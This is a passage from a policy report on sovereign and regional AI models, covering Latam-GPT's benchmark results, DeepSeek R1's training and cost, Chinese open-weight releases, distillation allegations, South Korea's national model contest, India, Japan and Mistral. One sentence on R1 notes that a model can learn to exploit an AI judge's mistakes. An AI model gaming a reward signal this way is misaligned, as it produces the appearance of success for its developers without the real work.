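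Araujo credits the regional text for Latam-GPT's lead on CHOCLO, arguing that Gemma and Qwen had not been trained on the relevant facts. But Llama also outscored both without any regional training, most likely because it is larger, and larger models tend to retain more obscure facts. Llama beat Gemma by 6.3 points and Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2, so the regional training added 1.9 points. With so many questions, that difference is more than chance, but it is a small gain from 300 billion tokens. CENIA also wrote the CHOCLO questions from selected texts, and if some of those texts were in the training data, Latam-GPT had an advantage.

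Gemma clearly scored highest on Trueque, a test with human-reviewed questions. Latam-GPT led Llama by 2.6 points on the same test, well within the margin of error for 500 questions.

The loss of general ability was much larger, at almost 16 points on MMLU-ProX. Araujo suspects that the model forgot some of what it knew during continued pretraining. That is plausible, but the comparison was with Meta's own assistant, so the loss may also reflect worse fine-tuning by CENIA. Sailor2 in Singapore fell behind Qwen's assistant only after fine-tuning. Testing the model from before fine-tuning would settle the question, but CENIA has not released those weights.

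A second regional model, PatagonIA, has had similar results. WideLabs and a Chilean institute developed the model, which specialises in Chilean Spanish. Karmim, Pino and colleagues tested it in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), using multiple-choice questions they generated from Wikipedia articles about 20 countries. In Latin American Spanish it scored 82.0%, about the same as OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%) and below the French Mistral-large (85.4%).

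The same study supports the complaint that general models cover the region poorly. Every model did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America, with a gap of almost seven points for Llama 3.1 8B. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored 71.6% on the Latin American questions, below Mistral's small model. A ministry that wants a model with local knowledge therefore cannot rely on general scores alone.

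### Money, computing, people and text

Latin America and the Caribbean account for 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of global AI investment, according to Soto and colleagues. The region's computing is also concentrated in Brazil, which has 121,000 teraflops (trillion operations per second) of high-performance computing, 14 times as much as second-placed Argentina. *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026) reports that Chile led the 2026 Latin American AI Index but has only 2.1% of the region's GPUs.

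CENIA lacked local chips but was able to adapt Llama by renting Amazon's. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 5 million H200 hours and cost $10 million at the same assumed price, more than three times Latam-GPT's whole budget. Brazil's national plan could cover that cost many times over, so Brazil's obstacles are priorities and staff more than money.

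AI staff are scarce partly because many leave the region. Using LinkedIn profiles, Soto and colleagues found that most countries in the region lose more people with AI skills than they gain. The outflow jumped in 2022 and has been especially heavy from Argentina and Venezuela. The share of workers with AI engineering skills is growing less than half as fast as it is worldwide, and 11 of the 19 countries in the index have no doctoral programme in AI. Florez, who is Peruvian, worked in Silicon Valley for over a decade before taking charge of Latam-GPT's pretraining, so such projects can bring some experience back to the region.

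The region produces plenty of text, but much of it is in archives that developers cannot use. Fifteen of the 19 countries score below 50 on a 100-point scale of data availability. CENIA gained access through agreements with one institution at a time, which is slow but gives later projects a list of willing partners.

### Is a regional model worth having?

Language is currently the weakest argument for Latam-GPT, because it supports Spanish, Portuguese and English, which foreign models handle well. Speakers of Quechua, Guaraní or Mapudungun would probably gain more from a regional model, just as Tamil and Burmese gained most from SEA-LION. CENIA plans to add Indigenous languages later. Dialect is a better argument, since BioBioChile's *80% de modelos de IA no logra reconocer el español chileno* (2026) reports that four in five AI models fail to recognise Chilean Spanish.

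For public services, CENIA's Latam-GPT compares poorly with foreign open-weight models such as Gemma 4 31B. Latam-GPT's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so it needs two 80-gigabyte GPUs, which would cost about $35,000 a year at $2 per hour each. Gemma 4 31B fits on one and did better in most of Araujo's tests. A town hall can run either model on its own machines, so both offer the same privacy. Soto and colleagues mention 15 Chilean public-service projects that use Latam-GPT directly or indirectly, but they counted them before the weights came out and don't say how many residents the projects serve.

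The regional text could also be useful without a regional model. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that curating data costs less than training a model, and that the data stays useful longer because newer models soon overtake the trained weights. For example, a developer can store Colombian regulations in a searchable collection and have the software insert the relevant passages into each request. Any model can use them, and an official can update the collection without retraining anything. This works better for facts that someone can look up than for tone or dialect.

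CENIA's staff still gained skills they would not have learned from only compiling documents, such as how to coordinate hundreds of GPUs. Those skills would help other governments in the region that have begun their own sovereign AI projects, including those of Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic. The strongest case for Latam-GPT is therefore that it trained its developers and gave institutions a reason to share text.

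Few people seem to have chosen LatamGPT itself so far. Latin America accounts for 15–20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps, mostly of foreign apps. In late July 2026, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads of the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,980 of a small tool that estimates how predictable a text is and can help developers filter training data. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve thousands of people and one developer can download several.

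## 2025 and 2026: China becomes the main source of open models

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, the larger Jais models and Latam-GPT all started from Meta's Llama. By late 2026 Meta was keeping its flagship models closed, and the strongest downloadable models came from Chinese companies. Most people outside the industry first noticed the change in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1.

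### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but hid the model's intermediate steps and did not explain its training. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence and described the training in detail.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with the company's own base model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They gave it questions whose answers software can check. A maths answer either matches the known result or does not, and a program either passes its tests or fails. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training software compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

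advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The software then makes the tokens in right answers slightly more likely and those in wrong answers slightly less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that sometimes answers correctly.

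Nobody has to write sample solutions or grade the reasoning. The team also avoided using a second AI model to judge answers to these questions, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with this method alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, so for R1 the team added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for staying in one language.

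| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 79.2 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1's output | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on R1's output | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

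R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding but trailed it in science. It answered 30% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1.

The two Qwen2.5-32B results in the table mattered most to developers elsewhere. DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Llama. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen improved far more from R1's examples than from over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to it. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on its own small base models, with no meaningful improvement. A university with a weak base model could not simply repeat DeepSeek's method, but it could download R1 and train its model on examples R1 generated.

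### What the reported cost left out

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. CTV News described this as much lower than the figures reported for American rivals, but it covers only the last stage of training. DeepSeek counted 147,000 GPU-hours, at $2 each, for training R1-Zero and R1 and producing some of the training data. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, had already taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at the same price, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The $294,000 is about 5% of the combined cost of $5.9 million.

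Even the larger sum leaves out salaries, data and earlier experiments. The final training runs for Meta's first LLaMA models took about 30% of the electricity used to develop them. If DeepSeek's final runs accounted for a similar share of its computing, its total computing bill would have been around $20 million. It also needed access to 2,048 GPUs, which would cost about $60 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each.

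Some people doubted the reported GPU-hours, but they are plausible. By the formula used earlier, V3 needed

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

To finish pretraining in the reported time, each GPU had to sustain 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, almost exactly the speed assumed for K2-Horizon. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number.

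Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours, on better chips, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. That was about 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek used for V3, and Meta's model was no stronger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that US export controls cannot completely prevent the targeted countries from building near-frontier models. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, considered chip bans a bigger problem than money.

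R1 showed that a company outside the richest American laboratories could build a reasoning model for tens of millions of dollars. This alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But the low cost depended on a strong base model and a team that had already built several. Most of the governments in this report had the money but not the team, so they gained more from R1's weights and published method than from its low cost. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that releasing these allowed others to verify and improve the algorithms.

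### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Other Chinese companies soon competed with DeepSeek to release the best open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 in sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI followed in July with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. A later version, Kimi K2.6, briefly led the Artificial Analysis ranking of open-weight models in April 2026, according to Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download*.

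Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, and it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' general index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

The blogger scaling01 was more sceptical in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot had reported results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, which is such a test, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 put K3 four to five months behind on Epoch AI's broader capability scale. K3 was clearly at the frontier in some kinds of programming,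 but not overall.

On 23 October, Moonshot presented K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning, covering "hundreds of downstream domains" according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier before. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on Hugging Face in early November. Within days, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index.

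Few developers can adapt a model this large. Standard training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 2.8 trillion parameters take up 45 terabytes, which would fill 560 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. AI Singapore used 64 GPUs to adapt its v3 models. Chinese companies owe their reputation to the giant models, but developers in other countries mostly build on smaller ones.

### Downloads, derivatives and government projects

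Qwen's many small versions explain much of China's reach. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) examined weekly download counts for 851,000 models on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and American companies for just under 16%. Individuals, community groups and developers elsewhere made up most of the rest. Stanford researchers reported in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that 63% of the derivative models uploaded that September were built on Chinese ones.

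Neither number measures use directly. Automated software may download the same small model every time it runs a test, and many Chinese developers get their models from a domestic site, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's counts miss. Derivatives range from serious research to compressed copies a hobbyist made in an afternoon. Their nationality can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek built one of its R1 derivatives on Llama, so any model based on that derivative has both Chinese and American origins.

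Government-backed projects give a different picture. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analysed the index that he and two colleagues compiled for the Center for a New American Security. Twenty-three language model projects outside the US and China had disclosed an existing base by the end of 2025. Some used several, for a total of 36:

| Base family | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
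| Llama | Meta, US | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, US | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, US | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

American companies thus supplied nearly two thirds of the bases. But the index covers projects from several years, and use of Qwen was growing. The index lists four new Qwen-based projects in 2025, one in each quarter, with two in Thailand and one each in the Emirates and Uganda. The fifth Qwen-based project, SEA-LION, is listed under 2023, but AI Singapore did not release a Qwen-based version until November 2025, so the use of Qwen in these projects grew faster than the index suggests.

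Three of the four new projects were in countries that the US treats as key partners. Chavez calculates that if this pace continues, about a quarter of new government-backed models could be built on Chinese weights by the end of 2027. Developers can also stop using Chinese models, as the Emirati university behind K2 Think did when it replaced Qwen with its own base model within three months.

By late 2026, China was the main source of the strongest open-weight models and probably of new derivatives, but not yet of the weights government projects were already using.

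### Why Chinese companies publish weights

A Chinese start-up has trouble winning foreign customers who have never heard of it or don't want to send it their data. If it publishes its model's weights, they can try the model on their own machines. Webster adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that other start-ups saw from DeepSeek's fame how a release could attract investors and staff. Alibaba has another reason to publish weights, since people who build on Qwen may later rent its cloud servers.

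Publishing weights also helps developers that are short of chips, because they have to divide their GPUs between training the next model and serving users. Once the weights are public, cloud companies in Singapore or Frankfurt can serve those users on their own GPUs. The developer loses that revenue, but it couldn't have met all the demand anyway.

Free weights put pressure on American companies' prices too, since any host can offer the model and customers can switch between hosts. But Moonshot no longer charges low prices. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also released the weights under a custom licence, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, so a government has to read the terms before building on the model.

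The Chinese state encourages openness but has not committed to it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said countries should "encourage open source and openness" and called for AI to remain secure and controllable in the same speech. Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control. Beijing could stop the releases at any time, and in October it drafted controls of its own.

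Rohozinski sees the releases as soft power, an invitation to build on Chinese weights rather than trust American companies whose terms Washington can change. That describes their appeal to other governments well, but it is a weaker explanation of why the companies publish, since they would have commercial reasons to do so without any such strategy. Those reasons also suggest that the companies may stop releasing weights when their position improves. Alibaba already keeps its largest Qwen models closed, and Chavez reports signs that it will go further.

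### Meta's retreat and the American response

Meta had been the main supplier of open weights until it kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed in 2026. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Internal reviews had found that the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed Meta's high-risk threshold before the company added safeguards. The risk without safeguards is the relevant measurement for open weights, because users can remove them. Meta also had less commercial reason to give its models away once it wanted to sell access to them.

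Developers who use Llama can no longer count on Meta for a better version. This affects projects such as Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Latam-GPT. Latam-GPT's base model was nearly two years old when CENIA released the finished model.

Other American companies have partly filled the gap. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, with 117 and 21 billion parameters. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. But OpenAI trained them mainly on English text and published only the finished reasoning models, which makes them awkward to adapt to other languages. Google has continued to publish its small Gemma models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family goes up to 550 billion parameters, and the company also shares much of its training data. Nvidia has a stronger reason than most companies to share its work, because it sells chips to people who run open models,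 whoever develops them.

Eight days after Moonshot announced K3, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and France's Mistral. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let more researchers find flaws. They acknowledged that nobody can recall released weights, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers to fund computing and shared training data and to avoid premature restrictions.

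Many of the signatories sell chips, servers, cloud services or applications, and would profit if models became cheap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, did not sign. Signing does not commit a company to publishing its best work, as Meta's signature shows. The letter contains little about allies or developing countries, which were central to the US government's case for open weights in 2024.

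Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Ergo therefore cost about an eighth as much per solved task. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. A government that wants American weights now has decent choices, but the best open model is still Chinese.

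### How much open models owe to closed ones

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. According to Axios, Anthropic alleged that the three companies used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, but it also has the server records. Copying on the alleged scale would matter, since DeepSeek had greatly improved small models with just 800,000 examples from R1. Unintended copying also happens. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's output, but that their web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

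Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, nevertheless does not believe K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation or anything like that". His opinion carries some weight because OpenAI would look better if its rivals had merely copied, but nobody outside Moonshot can measure how much K3 learned from Claude. scaling01 thinks distillation contributed something, and notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since autumn 2025. That faster improvement could also occur because developers who follow others know which approaches work, or because they train for the tests that everyone watches.

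In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation was the most efficient way to improve a small model that had a much stronger teacher. A model near the frontier has fewer teachers to learn from, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make it better than those teachers. Copying therefore probably saved Moonshot time and money, but it is unlikely to account for most of K3's ability, especially in the programming tasks where K3 matched or beat every American model.

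If Chinese developers rely heavily on closed American models, American companies could slow them down by checking customers' identities, blocking suspicious accounts and hiding more of their models' reasoning. Thai or Ugandan models built on future versions of Qwen or Kimi would then improve more slowly too. A ministry that chose Chinese weights to escape American control would still depend indirectly on American laboratories for much of its models' progress. Saudi Arabia's humain-m3 could also face a political problem, because it is built on a model from MiniMax, the company with the most alleged exchanges.

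If distillation contributes little, these countries depend instead on whether Chinese companies can afford to keep publishing and whether Beijing lets them. Developers can prepare for either case by keeping their text and tests separate from any one base model. AI Singapore was able to move SEA-LION from Qwen and Gemma to Nemotron this way.

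## 2025 and 2026: Korea, India, Japan, Europe and Canada train their own models

A developer that trains its own base model does not depend on Meta or Alibaba to publish another one. By mid-2026, about 40% of the government-backed model projects in CNAS's index had started from random weights, because more governments feared that foreign suppliers might cut them off. South Korea has made the most systematic attempt to train its own models.

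### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to develop a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. The ministry set up a contest in which judges score the models about every six months and the weakest team drops out. Fifteen consortia applied. In August the ministry picked five, led by the internet company Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (which grew out of a games company) and the start-up Upstage.

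For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the project's total budget at about $350 million. For the third round, the ministry promised each remaining team about 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. It estimates that renting them for six months costs 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). That is $6.80 per GPU-hour, more than three times the $2 assumed earlier, though a B200 does over twice as much arithmetic per hour as the older H200.

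Benchmarks count for 40 of the 100 points, a panel of ten experts for 35, and users for 25. LG won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points and NC AI came last, but an argument about what counts as a Korean model drew more attention than the scores.

### The dispute over foreign components

The project's guidelines required domestic design and pretraining and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign models. *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports that some people in the industry noted the guidelines did not explicitly require training from scratch, so the teams could disagree about whether a Korean model was allowed to include a smaller foreign component.

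Upstage was the first to face an accusation. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another AI start-up, claimed that its Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' layer-normalisation weights, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and found a similarity of 96.8%. The usual measure for two lists of weights, a and b, is cosine similarity:

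similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for proportional lists and close to 0 for unrelated lists that vary randomly around zero. But layer-normalisation weights usually start at 1. If two unrelated lists both average 1, and their numbers vary independently by 18%, the expected similarity is

1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

so Ko could have found this result without any copying. Upstage opened its training records at a public session the next day, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* recounts, and Ko apologised soon afterwards.

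The evidence against Naver was much stronger. Its model included a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. Most weights in an encoder start at random values around zero, so two encoders trained independently should have a similarity near zero. Naver's encoder and Alibaba's had a similarity of 99.5%. Naver did not deny using Alibaba's encoder, and the licence allowed it. The company said it had a comparable encoder of its own and could switch at any time.

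The ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the ministry's rule. Teams may use open-source tools, but they must start from newly initialised weights and train them on data they secured themselves, and no outside licence may restrict the finished model. The rule also covers auxiliary parts such as encoders. A senior official said on 27 January that teams may also draw on foreign open models if they can document their own design and pretraining, for example with logs of the model's prediction errors. The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* quotes an industry representative who believed that all five teams had started from Chinese designs. If so, a ban on borrowed designs would probably have disqualified them all.

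This rule makes sense if the aim is to teach Korean engineers to train models, but it is stricter than security of supply requires. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argues in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently, a right Naver already had.

The rule also allows foreign influence through training text. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom took most of its English web text from an Nvidia dataset and generated some of its synthetic text with other developers' open models.

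### How the strongest model lost

The ministry filled the empty place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff, and the four teams published new models in July 2026. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. Motif 3 has 314 billion and uses 13.2 billion, while Upstage's Solar Open 2 has 250 billion and uses 15 billion. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results, which the ministry published after Motif asked for them:

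| Team and model | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif 3 was far ahead on the index, but the ministry divided index scores by four, so a ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only 2.5 points. The ministry's own scores suggest that the user tests decided the outcome, although it denied that any one category did. Without those tests, Motif would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated.

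The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, who tried each model on its team's website. The tests were not blind, according to Kan and colleagues, so LG and SK Telecom may have benefited from their famous names. A polished website may have helped too, which is fair if the aim is a usable service but is little evidence of the model's quality. Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and found no sign of systematic memorisation.

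None of the four came close to the 95% target. According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the best Claude model scored 63 on the index that August. Motif 3 reached 75% of that score, and the models from the three teams that advanced reached between 49% and 59%.

The results are more impressive in relation to the cost. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing, including experiments, and call Motif 3 the best open-weight model from outside China at the time. SK Telecom's training run took about

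6 × (33 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (8.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

or half as much as DeepSeek-V3. The company budgeted for 512 B200 GPUs over about 70 days, which would cost just under $6 million at the ministry's rental price. It had collected 16.2 trillion tokens but could afford to train on only about half of them.

Training from scratch let Korean teams design their own tokenizers. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage's tokenizer averages 5.40 bytes per token on general Korean text, compared with 4.36 for Qwen3.5's, the best foreign tokenizer Upstage tested. Solar Open 2 therefore needs 19% fewer tokens than Qwen3.5 for the same text, which makes it cheaper to run. A team that adapted Qwen would have to extend the tokenizer and retrain the model to get a similar reduction.

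Training a model from scratch also gives a developer experience. Motif designed its own architecture, training method and low-level GPU software, which it would not have needed to do if it had adapted someone else's model. Good Korean is a weaker reason to train from scratch, since adaptation greatly improved SEA-LION's Tamil and Burmese for much less money.

### Seoul adds a second project

By autumn the government had decided that the contest alone would not produce a frontier model. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared as a preview in April 2026, had changed the competition. The government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier project, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Most of the money, 3.9 trillion won, would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and the other 800 billion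 would go towards training data. The GPU budget comes to about $290,000 per GPU, so it presumably covers much more than chips. The state would take a stake in the project, possibly through a new company, and the participating firms would have to match its investment.

The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The ministry planned to invite applications in December 2026, once parliament passed the budget, and to choose the participants around February 2027, as 이 (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. It expected to name the contest's two winners in the same month, who could join the new project or adapt their models to particular industries.

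Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both projects are needed. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, he predicts that companies and public bodies would use the frontier model if it succeeded. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answers that many industries need models that are cheap, fast and specialised. This is true of a factory that checks millions of parts a day, which has no use for a model that can prove theorems. But a company could make a specialised model by shrinking or fine-tuning a larger one, so meeting that need doesn't require training a second national model from scratch.

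### India

India's government supports several developers with subsidised computing through its IndiaAI Mission. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model and allocated it 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months. That is up to 18 million GPU-hours, worth $36 million at $2 per GPU-hour. South Korea has not given any one team as much computing.

Sarvam's main 2025 model was still an adaptation of the French Mistral Small. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, the company presented two mixture-of-experts models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trained the smaller one on about 16 trillion tokens. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, showed Param2 at the same summit. Param2 has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages. The IndiaAI Mission has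 promised BharatGen nearly 10 billion rupees, or about $110 million.

Training their own models let both developers build tokenizers for Indian scripts and choose model sizes to suit Indian budgets. Those advantages may not have justified the expense, since the developers could have adapted a foreign model to Hindi or Telugu for much less, as AI Singapore did with Tamil. A stronger reason for the spending is that India now has teams that can train a model of 100 billion parameters, which Sarvam could not have learned to do by adapting a Mistral model.

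### Japan's factories and Sakana's borrowed models

Japan is aiming at models for robots and other machines that have to interpret images, sounds and sensor readings, a field where there are fewer models to download. Noetra, which the government's industrial research agency NEDO selected for support, plans to build them. It has 44 investors, including MUFG Bank. Sony, Honda, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks take part. Preferred Networks already makes Japanese language models called PLaMo for finance, healthcare and manufacturing.

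Japanese manufacturers have decades of records from their factory floors, but they compete with each other and don't want to hand them over. Brookings suggests federated training, in which the data stays in each factory. Every company trains a copy of the shared model on its own machines and sends back only the changed weights, which a central server averages:

w = Σ<sub>k</sub> (n<sub>k</sub> / n) w<sub>k</sub>

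Here w<sub>k</sub> are the weights from company k, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of examples it used, and n is the total. The server then sends out the average for another round. The method works less well if the factories' data differ widely, because their corrections move the weights in different directions.

Noetra has yet to show that it needs to train from scratch. Brookings itself advises using foreign open weights wherever a developer can adapt them safely and cheaply, though a suitable base may not exist because few developers publish models trained on industrial sensor data. China is also strong in this field. It accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Noetra would still depend on Nvidia for about 27,500 Rubin GPUs, nearly three times as many as Seoul's frontier project.

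Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose founders came from Google, has avoided most of the cost of pretraining. Its Fugu Ultra system sends work to American laboratories' models, and Sakana claims that the system performs at the level of Claude Mythos, according to Axios. If one supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model, Sakana can switch to another. That would have helped when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, but it would not help if Washington restricted all American frontier models at once.

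### Mistral

Three researchers who had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral AI in Paris in 2023. Their first model was small enough to run on one GPU, and they reported that it beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they tried.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Open |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion (13 billion in use) | Open |
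| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Open for research, paid licence for commercial use |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion in use) | Open |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Open |

Mistral trained these models itself, so it could decide which to give away and which to sell. It also supplied models to other developers, including those of Thailand's Typhoon and India's Sarvam. A company that only adapted Llama could not have become such a supplier, because its customers would have gone to Meta.

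Mistral has raised far more than most developers outside the United States and China. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Mistral wants to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. That would be about a thirtieth of the world's present AI data centre capacity. To finance the construction, Mistral is asking European companies to commit to several years of computing purchases, because no single customer could support building on that scale. ASML's chief executive has endorsed the plan, but ASML is a large shareholder and would profit from it.

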